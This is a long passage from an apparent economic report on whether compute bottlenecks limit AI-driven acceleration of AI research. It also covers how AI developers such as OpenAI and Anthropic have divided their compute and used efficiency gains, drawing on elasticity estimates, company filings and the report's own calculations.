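This loss may be smaller than it sounds. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews for *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which AI researchers thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. By that estimate, ten times as many researchers sharing the same compute would progress six times as fast, before any loss from duplicated work. If another tenfold cut in compute per researcher had the same effect, a hundred times as many researchers would progress 36 times as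 fast. These are guesses about conditions nobody has worked under, and the second cut could easily slow researchers more than the first.

Greenblatt responds to the concern about compute for experiments by arguing that better software also reduces the compute they need, except when they train a model from scratch. Many experiments only run an existing model or fine-tune it, for instance to test a new way of prompting or a new set of practice problems. When inference needs a quarter of the compute, researchers can run up to four times as many of these experiments with the same total compute. The inference gain doesn't reduce the compute needed for experiments that consist of training on ordinary text.

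Gains in training efficiency can help with tests of that kind, but only if the developer limits how far it raises its models' capability. Suppose a developer has enough experiment compute for eight training runs as large as the one for its best model, and training becomes four times as efficient. If it keeps its models at the same level of capability, it can do 32 runs at that level. If it instead uses the gain to train a better model with the same physical compute, it can still do only eight runs at the new model's scale. When ideas have to be tested near the frontier, the developer therefore has to trade the fourth use of a gain, more experiments, against a better model.

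### Whether labour can replace experiments

Researchers can sometimes make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder, for example by choosing more promising ideas, designing smaller tests or finding bugs before a run starts. Economists use the elasticity of substitution (σ) to measure how well one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a fixed amount of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so the scarcer input eventually limits output.

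The table shows how much total research effort grows when labour increases and experiment compute stays the same. The figures are original calculations using the standard formula with equal weights on labour and compute.

| σ | 100 times as much labour | 10,000 times as much labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.89 | 7.3× | 30× | about 325× |
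| 1 | 10× | 100× | no limit |
| 2 | 30× | 2,550× | no limit |

How far the elasticity is below 1 matters as much as whether it is below 1. At 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour achieves nearly all of the possible gain, while at 0.89, research effort can grow more than a hundredfold before reaching the limit.

A developer can also move compute between AI researchers and experiments. Suppose it starts with an equal split and each AI researcher then needs only a hundredth as much compute. If σ is 1, it should keep the equal split. If σ is 0.5, it should cut the researchers' share to 9% and give the rest to experiments, which would raise research effort 3.3-fold, compared with twofold under the equal split. If σ is 2, it should give the researchers 99%. (These are original calculations using the same formula.) So when labour and experiments are complements, much of the benefit of more efficient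 inference comes from moving compute to experiments.

Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1 and give labour and experiments equal weight, which they acknowledge is an important assumption. With a σ of 1, an input's weight determines how much research grows when that input grows alone. If labour had a weight of one-third instead of one-half and nothing else changed, their median r would fall from 1.2 to 0.8 (calculated from their formula), and progress would slow from the start.

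### Estimates from AI companies' spending

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changes in wages and compute prices. If wages double relative to compute prices, a cost-minimising company will double its compute per employee when σ is 1, quadruple it when σ is 2, and leave it unchanged when σ is 0.

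The data consist of 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements or salary websites.

They fitted the data in two ways. The first treats total research compute as the input. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, since an experiment that was informative for GPT-2 may be much less informative for GPT-4.

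| Data or method | σ, total research compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Wage changes predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The two methods give opposite answers. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, so by the first method compute was replacing labour. By the second method, each near-frontier experiment became more expensive because models grew so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which makes them look like complements to labour. The main estimate of the elasticity is negative, which a true elasticity can't be, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

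The first result is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu say that the estimates with different compute prices are qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make compute and labour weak complements instead of substitutes. 0.89 is also too close to 1 for the data to distinguish the two cases.

The second estimate depends on a very rough assumption about research compute, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu set it to one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the estimate depends only on whether companies employed fewer people when wages rose relative to compute prices, at a given level of training compute (this report's own observation, based on their equation). The estimate could be badly wrong if companies actually ran more large experiments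 each year, or fewer.

In Whitfill and Wu's model of AI research, if σ is above 1, progress on fixed hardware accelerates as long as the growing workforce outweighs the rising difficulty of finding improvements. If σ is below 1, a larger workforce isn't enough. Progress would accelerate only if each discovery made the next so much easier that even a fixed human workforce could produce accelerating progress, which they find implausible.

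### Arguments against a compute bottleneck

Davidson has replied that complementary inputs don't prevent acceleration if software improvements increase both. When models take half as much compute to run and to train, a developer can have twice as many AI researchers and run twice as many experiments of a given kind. With a σ of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour alone only doubles research effort, but a hundredfold increase in both inputs raises it a hundredfold. Whitfill accepted that complementarity then matters only if one input stops growing.

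This reply holds for total compute but not necessarily for near-frontier experiments, because better algorithms also raise the frontier. Davidson answers that a developer could stop raising the capability of its models for a while and train equally good ones with less and less compute. Each frontier-scale experiment would then need less compute. The developer could use the larger research output to find further improvements, then return to training better models. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the AI researchers can keep making progress at their existing level of ability.

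Software gains also change the first estimate if experiment compute is measured in physical units. If the efficiency of experiments has grown three times as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as wages relative to compute prices, the estimate would fall from 2.58 to about 1.4 (an original calculation). Compute and labour would still be substitutes, but much weaker ones.

Davidson and Houlden also cite surveys in which five AI researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would be with 30 AI systems for every human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast and averaged 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, the average implies that software would improve about ten times as fast. The researchers gave higher estimates when they considered each source of improvement separately. Answers this high are hard to reconcile with a σ of 0.5 and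 equal weights, which would limit the gain to a factor of two, but five people's guesses are weak evidence.

They also imagine a company with one-thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking at one-thirtieth of the speed. They suggest that if this company would progress much more slowly, then adding researchers should make progress much faster. This doesn't follow if the inputs are complements. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, cutting labour by a factor of 900 would make research about 450 times slower, but increasing labour 900-fold would only about double its speed (an original calculation).

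Strict complementarity is also hard to reconcile with the leading companies' hiring. If σ were zero and the number of near-frontier experiments had stayed constant, as Whitfill and Wu assume, hiring more researchers would have added nothing unless there had been too few to begin with. Yet these companies' staff has grown by a factor of about two to three each year. Many of the new employees may have been hired for products and sales, but it would be odd for so much research hiring to have had no effect.

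The data also don't account for differences in the quality of labour. When compute is scarce, adding a copy of a mediocre researcher may have a very different effect from adding a researcher who chooses better experiments. In *TasteVal*, better AI researchers reached the same results with less experiment compute. If this holds for large projects, a shortage of experiment compute is a reason to train a better model instead of running more copies.

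### How companies divide their research compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between compute for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. Training compute makes models more capable, while the other two help produce better algorithms. A shortage of any of the three can weaken the feedback from better models to faster research.

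Data on how companies divide their spending are incomplete. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments, with similar proportions at several Chinese companies. Another estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. No company has published the share it spends on running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started below 1%.

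Cunningham and colleagues work out when progress would accelerate without growth in human labour or compute. They multiply three quantities:

1. The growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They put both at threefold a year, so the ratio on a logarithmic scale is 1.
2. The increase in research effort from a small increase in capability, measured on an index that combines many AI benchmarks.
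3. The increase in capability from better algorithms, which they estimate at 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and scores on the index.

Progress accelerates if the product is above 1, which, with their figures, requires each additional point on the index to raise research effort by at least 15%. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Claude models gained 16 points over roughly the same period, so productivity rose by 9% per point. They conclude that progress isn't yet accelerating on its own, but that the effect of AI on research seems to be growing.

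This conclusion depends on how fast algorithms have improved. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, while research effort still tripled, the threshold would be 7%, below their rough estimate of 9%. The 9% is probably too high, however. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is an overestimate, and labour is only part of research. If it accounted for a third of research effort, the same gain would amount to only about 3% a point. (The 7% and the 3% are original calculations.)

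They also describe a way to calculate the second quantity from the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. The method uses Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates, which in their units correspond to an exchange rate c of about 1 to 2. Progress would then accelerate if the product of that share, c and the first quantity were above 1. The table shows the share this would require (an original calculation).

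| c | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 32% |
| 2 | 50% | 24% |

These shares count only the benefit of better models. If the gains also reduced the compute needed for inference, a developer could run more copies, and the required share would be lower. But the share may not stay high. If labour and experiments are complements, a company should move spending towards experiments as its AI researchers become cheaper. Progress could then accelerate for a while and slow down again.

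Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the software than others. They suggest it may help more with inference, where a developer can quickly check whether a change works, than with new model designs, which take compute-heavy experiments to test. A shortage of compute for experiments might therefore shift progress towards more efficient inference, regardless of what the developer prefers.

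Gains from improving one part of a system can also run out. Suppose two processes each account for half of a system's compute, and AI makes one 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls only by about half, and further progress depends on the other process. Similarly, if the best algorithms need larger training runs to be useful, algorithmic research on fixed hardware will eventually stop producing better models. Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found so many algorithms that need larger runs because compute was growing. With fixed hardware, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at the existing scale.

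Tadepalli leaves out training compute and experiment compute as possible bottlenecks in order to study how AI labour replaces human labour. In this model, greater efficiency lets AI do more work per unit of compute, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so running more copies of the same AI gives diminishing returns as long as people have to do some of the work.

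*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that hardware is fixed. It models several kinds of research that help one another, and an economy in which higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Extra output can pay for more chips, so inference sold to customers could eventually help pay for experiments. This loop is slower than improving software because chips and data centres take time to build.

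In a research note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list shortages of data, experiments, training compute and inference compute among the reasons an acceleration might fade. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Random assignment matters because hiring, wages, compute prices and model sizes all changed together in the existing data. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such a trial would be expensive, and suggest reducing the cost by using AI systems instead of human researchers. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

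The managers' answers would have to be very precise to reveal σ. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if it is 1 and 46% if it is 2. A hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort 2-fold, 10-fold and 30-fold for the same values of σ. (These are original calculations.) Few companies could vary a human team that much, but a trial with AI researchers could, and it could also vary the model's capability separately from the number of copies.

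Researchers would also need to test how well small training runs predict what works in large ones. If small runs are reliable, total experiment compute is the right measure, and software gains can increase the number of useful experiments. If small runs are unreliable, the number of near-frontier runs matters more. Only a company with enough compute for frontier training could test this fully. An outside group could measure how σ changes across smaller scales, but it would have to extrapolate to the largest models.

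## What developers have done with the savings

AI companies rarely say how they divide their compute, but outside estimates and the documents that several companies filed before selling shares now give a rough picture. These sources also show what happened to spending as models became more efficient.

### Final training runs and other research

Most of the compute that developers buy for research and development (R&D) does not go into training the models they release. Denain and Wu estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

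| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, failed ideas and models that the companies never released.

The Chinese companies disclosed their R&D spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu converted the FLOP used to train each model into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different prices and chip speeds. They matched each period of spending with the models that came out one quarter later, because a company pays for training before it releases a model.

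MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is probably too low, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its R&D figure leaves out the hardware the company owns.

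These are all shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

If final runs take so little of the budget, a developer saves little by making only those runs cheaper. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so its final runs took about 7% of the total. A fourfold gain in training efficiency, used only to rebuild the same models, would have saved about 5% of OpenAI's compute budget. If all its other R&D had also needed only a quarter of the compute, the saving would have been 55%. (These are original calculations.) Most of the possible saving therefore comes from experiments, provided the developer doesn't use the gain to make them larger.

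### Research and serving users

In 2024, about $1.8 billion of OpenAI's cloud spending, or 26%, went to uses other than R&D, mostly serving users. This excludes the compute that Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks that compute could have been up to a quarter as large as OpenAI's own computing capacity. Including that much would raise the 26% share to 41%.

The newest figures come from Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026 before a planned share sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) combines these accounts with its own estimate of the cost of free users:

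| Use of compute at Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Paying customers | at most 44% | at most 27% |
| Free users | at most 5% | at most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least 51% | at least 66% |

By these estimates, about 71% of the increase in spending went to training, research and internal use, and 21% to serving paying customers. Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, while the cost of serving those customers grew 2.3-fold.

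Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for all purposes and doesn't disclose how it decides to divide it. It told investors that customers consistently wanted more than it could supply. The fall in the share of compute used for serving may therefore partly reflect a shortage of chips, as well as more efficient inference and a decision to favour research.

### Testing the forecast of rough parity

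In an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil forecast that developers would spend similar amounts on training and inference, with neither ten times as large as the other. Whether this forecast was correct depends on what counts as training.

If only final runs count, OpenAI spent $0.48 billion on training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users, so training took 21% of the two combined. If all R&D counts, the share is 74%. (Both are calculated from the estimates above.)

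The narrow count leaves out compute that the developer can't avoid using. Generating synthetic data and the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning is part of training, even though it is done through inference. Failed runs and smaller-scale tests also count as training if a larger model needs proportionally more of them. The wide count includes too much. It covers research into algorithms that will improve many later models, whereas Erdil's theory takes the algorithms as given. It also covers AI agents run for the company's own staff, whose work may be unrelated to the next model.

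The fairest simple test compares all the compute used to develop models with all the compute used to serve outside users, including free users and those served through other companies' clouds. By this measure, development took between 59% and 74% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, depending on how much Microsoft used. At Anthropic it took about half in early 2025 and two-thirds a year later. If these splits were optimal, the exchange rate c would be between about 1 and 3, compared with the 0.5 to 2 that most of the techniques in Villalobos and Atkinson's survey suggest.

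Fast growth would also make development's share of compute look larger than it is over a model's life, because a developer pays for training before it serves users. If a developer spent equal amounts on a model's development and its use, with the use coming six months later, and its spending grew 3.8-fold a year, as Anthropic's did, development would take 66% of its compute in any one period (an original calculation). That matches Anthropic's share for 2026, but this adjustment doesn't explain the even split in 2025, when its spending was also growing quickly.

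The forecast holds, though it was unlikely to fail. Even by the narrow count, spending on training and spending on inference are within a factor of ten of each other. Erdil expected inference to dominate if the forecast failed, but Anthropic's spending has moved towards research.

### Better models and cheaper ones

Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. GPT-4.5 used a very large amount of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from general text. By 2025, extra compute improved models more in post-training. Scaling up post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken OpenAI too long, so it applied more post-training to a smaller model. Epoch AI expected later models to use more compute again.

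In an example with invented numbers, a developer uses 100 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on post-training. Doubling the pre-training would take another 100 units, while making the post-training 30 times as large would take only 29. A model with 30 units of each would take 60 units in total instead of 101. If the extra post-training more than makes up for the reduced pre-training, the model is better and takes less compute to train. This works only while post-training is a small part of the total.

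With GPT-5, OpenAI improved its best model while using less training compute, because it had found a better use for each unit of compute. GPT-5 is therefore a poor example of choosing lower cost over capability. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from extra inference compute, which users pay for, since a model that reasons at length writes many more tokens.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Sol came close to the performance of GPT-6 Astra, which it had released that same month, at about a fifth of the cost. Epoch AI reported a 13-fold annual fall in the cost of completed tasks. At that rate, a fivefold saving would take about seven and a half months (an original calculation), so OpenAI is unlikely to have got the whole saving from algorithms it discovered after finishing Astra. It could have trained a smaller model on Astra's outputs, trained it for longer, shortened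 its answers or accepted a lower profit. Coming close to Astra's performance may also be much cheaper than matching it, because the last few points tend to cost the most.

Anthropic said the same month that Claude Opus 5.5 matched another of its new models, Fable 5.1, on most work. It also said Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical work. Anthropic attributed this to "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency" and said it had preserved its margins, according to Tom's Hardware. If the margins stayed the same, Anthropic's own cost per task must have fallen along with the price. Better algorithms could have caused this, but so could newer chips, a smaller model or fewer tokens per task.

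These are companies' claims about their own products, and "most work" may leave out the hardest tasks, where a better model is worth the most. Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of AI researchers offer a partial check. A run with Opus 5.5 cost about as much as one with Opus 5.0 at maximum effort, so the 40% saving didn't appear there, though the cost of those runs may have included more than the model's own tokens.

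Without the models' size and training compute, outsiders can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of extra training, so the pairs of models are better evidence of how developers behave than of algorithmic gains. Both companies introduced a more capable model and within weeks offered something close to it for less, so a buyer who doesn't need the very best results benefits from the expensive model almost at once.

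### AI labour inside the companies

Developers have also used more efficient inference for their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI published a chart of how much its median researcher used coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. According to the software developer Willison (2026), use was close to zero in February, then rose to about $50 a day by April, $150 by June and roughly $600 by late August. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) estimated in October that use had recently been doubling about every month.

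These amounts are based on the prices customers pay. OpenAI's own costs are presumably much lower. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving its customers. At the same margin, $600 of use would cost OpenAI about $90.

Growth was slow in early July and then suddenly sped up. Willison's best guess is that researchers had just received the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model led OpenAI to run more inference, and the two uses of an efficiency gain, training and inference, supported each other. Growth models of AI research compare a better model with more copies of the old one, but a developer may want many more copies because the model has improved.

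At $600 a day each, 1,000 researchers would spend about $220 million a year, or 1.3% of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI spent on cloud compute in 2025 (an original calculation). The true share could be higher, because a few heavy users can raise the average well above the median. If spending doubled every month for four more months, the share would reach about 21%, close to the lowest at which progress might accelerate on its own under the assumptions of Cunningham and colleagues. Their threshold is a share of research spending alone, so OpenAI would reach it somewhat sooner.

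Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once. That is nearly six per employee, since the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Claude wrote more than 90% of that month's contributions to the company's code. Still, by the usual rules of thumb, 30,000 is less than a tenth of the number of copies that the compute used to train a leading model could run. The gap is smaller if the agents work with long documents.

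Counts of agents and lines of code don't measure research. Thirty thousand agents may repeat each other's work or wait for the same chips to run their experiments. However, Anthropic expects the effect on research to become large soon. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company gave investors a new warning in November that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Anthropic based the warning on its internal estimates and its expectations for future models.

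### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

In early 2025, many commentators expected efficiency gains to reduce spending on chips. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, then built a reasoning model, R1, on it. The commentators reasoned that developers would buy fewer chips if they could do the same work with a tenth of the compute.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, replied with the Jevons paradox, in which people sometimes use more of a resource when they learn to use it efficiently. An essay Epoch AI published at the time supported his conclusion but not his argument. Studies of energy markets usually find that efficiency reduces total use. More economical cars, for instance, have mostly cut fuel use, though more efficient use of water has often increased consumption. There is no general law, so determining the effect of efficiency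 in AI requires evidence about AI.

According to the essay, what businesses do with the savings depends on how easily AI can replace other things people spend money on, above all human labour. If AI replaces them easily, lower costs lead businesses to move spending from wages to AI, and compute's share of the economy rises. Otherwise, businesses keep the savings.

The essay gives two reasons to expect more spending. Better algorithms make a large training run more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a better model. They also make AI services cheaper and better, so customers buy more of them. DeepSeek's new methods included a more compact way of storing earlier text and a better way of balancing work among the model's expert subnetworks. These methods should also help in runs much larger than DeepSeek's own, which gives the biggest developers a reason to train larger models. Distillation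 gives them much less reason to do so, since it mostly helps others copy existing models.

The main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly, so efficiency doesn't always reduce spending. This doesn't show that efficiency caused the rise, because spending might have grown even faster if developers had needed more compute for each result.

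As ordinary computing got cheaper, its share of the US economy rose and then fell. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy in 2000, then shrank as a share after the dot-com crash. Epoch AI suggests that many people by then had the computing they wanted. It expects spending on AI to follow a different path if AI can do most kinds of work. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy and computer hardware about 0.6%, so compute spending could grow 100-fold as a share before it matched wages.

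### How demand responds to price

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. With an elasticity of 1.5, a price cut of 1% increases use by about 1.5%. The next table is an original calculation for inference that becomes four times as efficient, assuming the developer passes the whole saving on to customers.

| Price elasticity | Amount of AI work sold | Compute used for it, and customers' spending |
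|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 0.5× |
| 1 | 4× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 8× | 2× |
| 2 | 16× | 4× |

The elasticity also affects whether an inference gain leaves more or less compute for training a better model. Suppose that a developer with a fixed number of chips uses half of them for inference, which then becomes four times as efficient. If the elasticity is 0.5, serving customers takes only a quarter of the chips, and the developer can use the rest for training. If it is 1.5, meeting demand would take every chip, so the developer must raise prices, turn customers away or stop training.

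Epoch AI's essay doesn't estimate the elasticity, and the companies' accounts don't reveal it. If the price of a given quality fell 5- to 10-fold in a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found, and nothing else changed, 14-fold growth in Anthropic's revenue would imply an elasticity of 2.1 to 2.6 (an original calculation). But Anthropic's models could also do more, it sold new products, and customers learned how to use them. Any of these would raise sales at the same price, so the true elasticity could be well below 2.

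Developers may also keep the saving. For each dollar of revenue, Anthropic had 12 cents left after serving costs in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents a year later. Part of the increase probably came from using its chips more fully, since it had ordered capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and demand then surged. Anthropic could spend any of the increase that came from cheaper inference on research, which would turn an inference gain into a better model without changing how it used its existing chips.

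### Spending after DeepSeek

Developers' spending kept rising after the DeepSeek releases. OpenAI's reported cloud bill grew from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. Anthropic's reportedly grew from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion over the same period, though its prospectus gives $7.33 billion for 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, nearly five times as much as a year earlier.

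The same is true of the wider market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that most of the world's AI compute is used outside the leading developers. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips are better suited to running agents. Some of the recent savings in inference therefore came from hardware.

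Anthropic's contracts will make it hard for the company to spend less as its algorithms become more efficient. By November 2026 it had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and it expects to incur half of that before December 2030. Its agreements with Google and Amazon, which account for at least $230 billion, require a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips. If a new method halves the compute its customers need, Anthropic will mostly have to find another use for the chips it has already agreed to pay for.

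Whether that position is good or dangerous depends on whether demand keeps growing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 but grew by less than half in the third, and raises the possibility that demand for products such as its coding tool, Claude Code, is close to saturation. In a saturated market, greater efficiency would reduce the compute needed to serve customers, as it does in the row for an elasticity of 0.5.

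Anthropic says it ran short of chips. In the third quarter it paid for $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts, at well above its long-term prices, and it expects to use more. Rijo notes that this was one of the two main reasons for its operating loss that quarter. A company with spare capacity would have no reason to pay those prices, so a shortage seems more likely than saturation, at least for now. But some of the extra compute may have gone to research, in which case the spending is weak evidence of customer demand. Anthropic earned about $1.71 of revenue per dollar spent on compute that quarter, down from $2.08 the quarter before (calculated from the reported third-quarter figures).

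### Who benefits first

An efficiency gain at one developer soon affects the others. Pilz and colleagues explain that the price of hardware determines how much compute a given budget buys, and the algorithms determine how well a model performs with that compute. When hardware gets cheaper or algorithms improve, developers can reach the same performance for less money and better performance on the same budget.

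In one hypothetical scenario, a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual have fixed budgets and equal access to new methods. At first, none of them can afford to train a model with a certain new capability. As efficiency improves, the large developer can afford it first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then, the large developer has moved on to a more capable model.

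The leader loses this advantage when better performance stops being useful. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer gains almost nothing from training a better one, and its rivals catch up. Pilz and colleagues also account for growing budgets and secret methods, both of which extend the lead. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. It also stopped publishing how its models work.

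Their model doesn't specify how long the others need, but one can calculate it from a difference in budgets. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about 18 times as much on final training runs as Z.ai did. The table gives this report's own calculations of how long Z.ai would take to reach a capability after OpenAI did, if the ratio between their budgets stayed the same.

| Annual growth in what each developer's training budget can achieve | Z.ai's delay |
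|---|---|
| 3× (slow estimate of algorithmic progress, fixed budgets) | 2.6 years |
| 10× (fast estimate, fixed budgets) | 15 months |
| 30× (fast estimate, budgets that triple each year) | 10 months |

The measured delay is shorter. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. On the table's assumptions, a delay that short would require growth of about 200-fold a year. The comparison is rough because it covers one field and uses budgets from 2024 and 2025, and Z.ai may have narrowed the spending gap since then. Companies also sometimes hold back their best models, which makes the measured delay shorter than the real one.

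But smaller developers can also catch up by reading the leaders' published work, hiring people who know the methods and training on the answers of better models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for such training. Denain and Wu reason that followers should need fewer experiments and could put more of their R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

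The other half of the model, that the biggest spenders reach a given level of capability first, is fairly accurate. In September 2026, the top three models on Epoch AI's overall capability index came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But budgets don't determine the exact order. In 2025, Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute, but a year later its Fable 5.1 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on software engineering.

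Because competitors catch up quickly, leading developers have a reason to use much of each efficiency gain for better models. If a leader only made its current model cheaper, within months it would be competing with open-weight models of similar quality at prices close to cost. A developer with a new capability can charge more for it until others match it. Cheaper inference also matters during those months, because a developer short of chips can serve more customers before its lead disappears.
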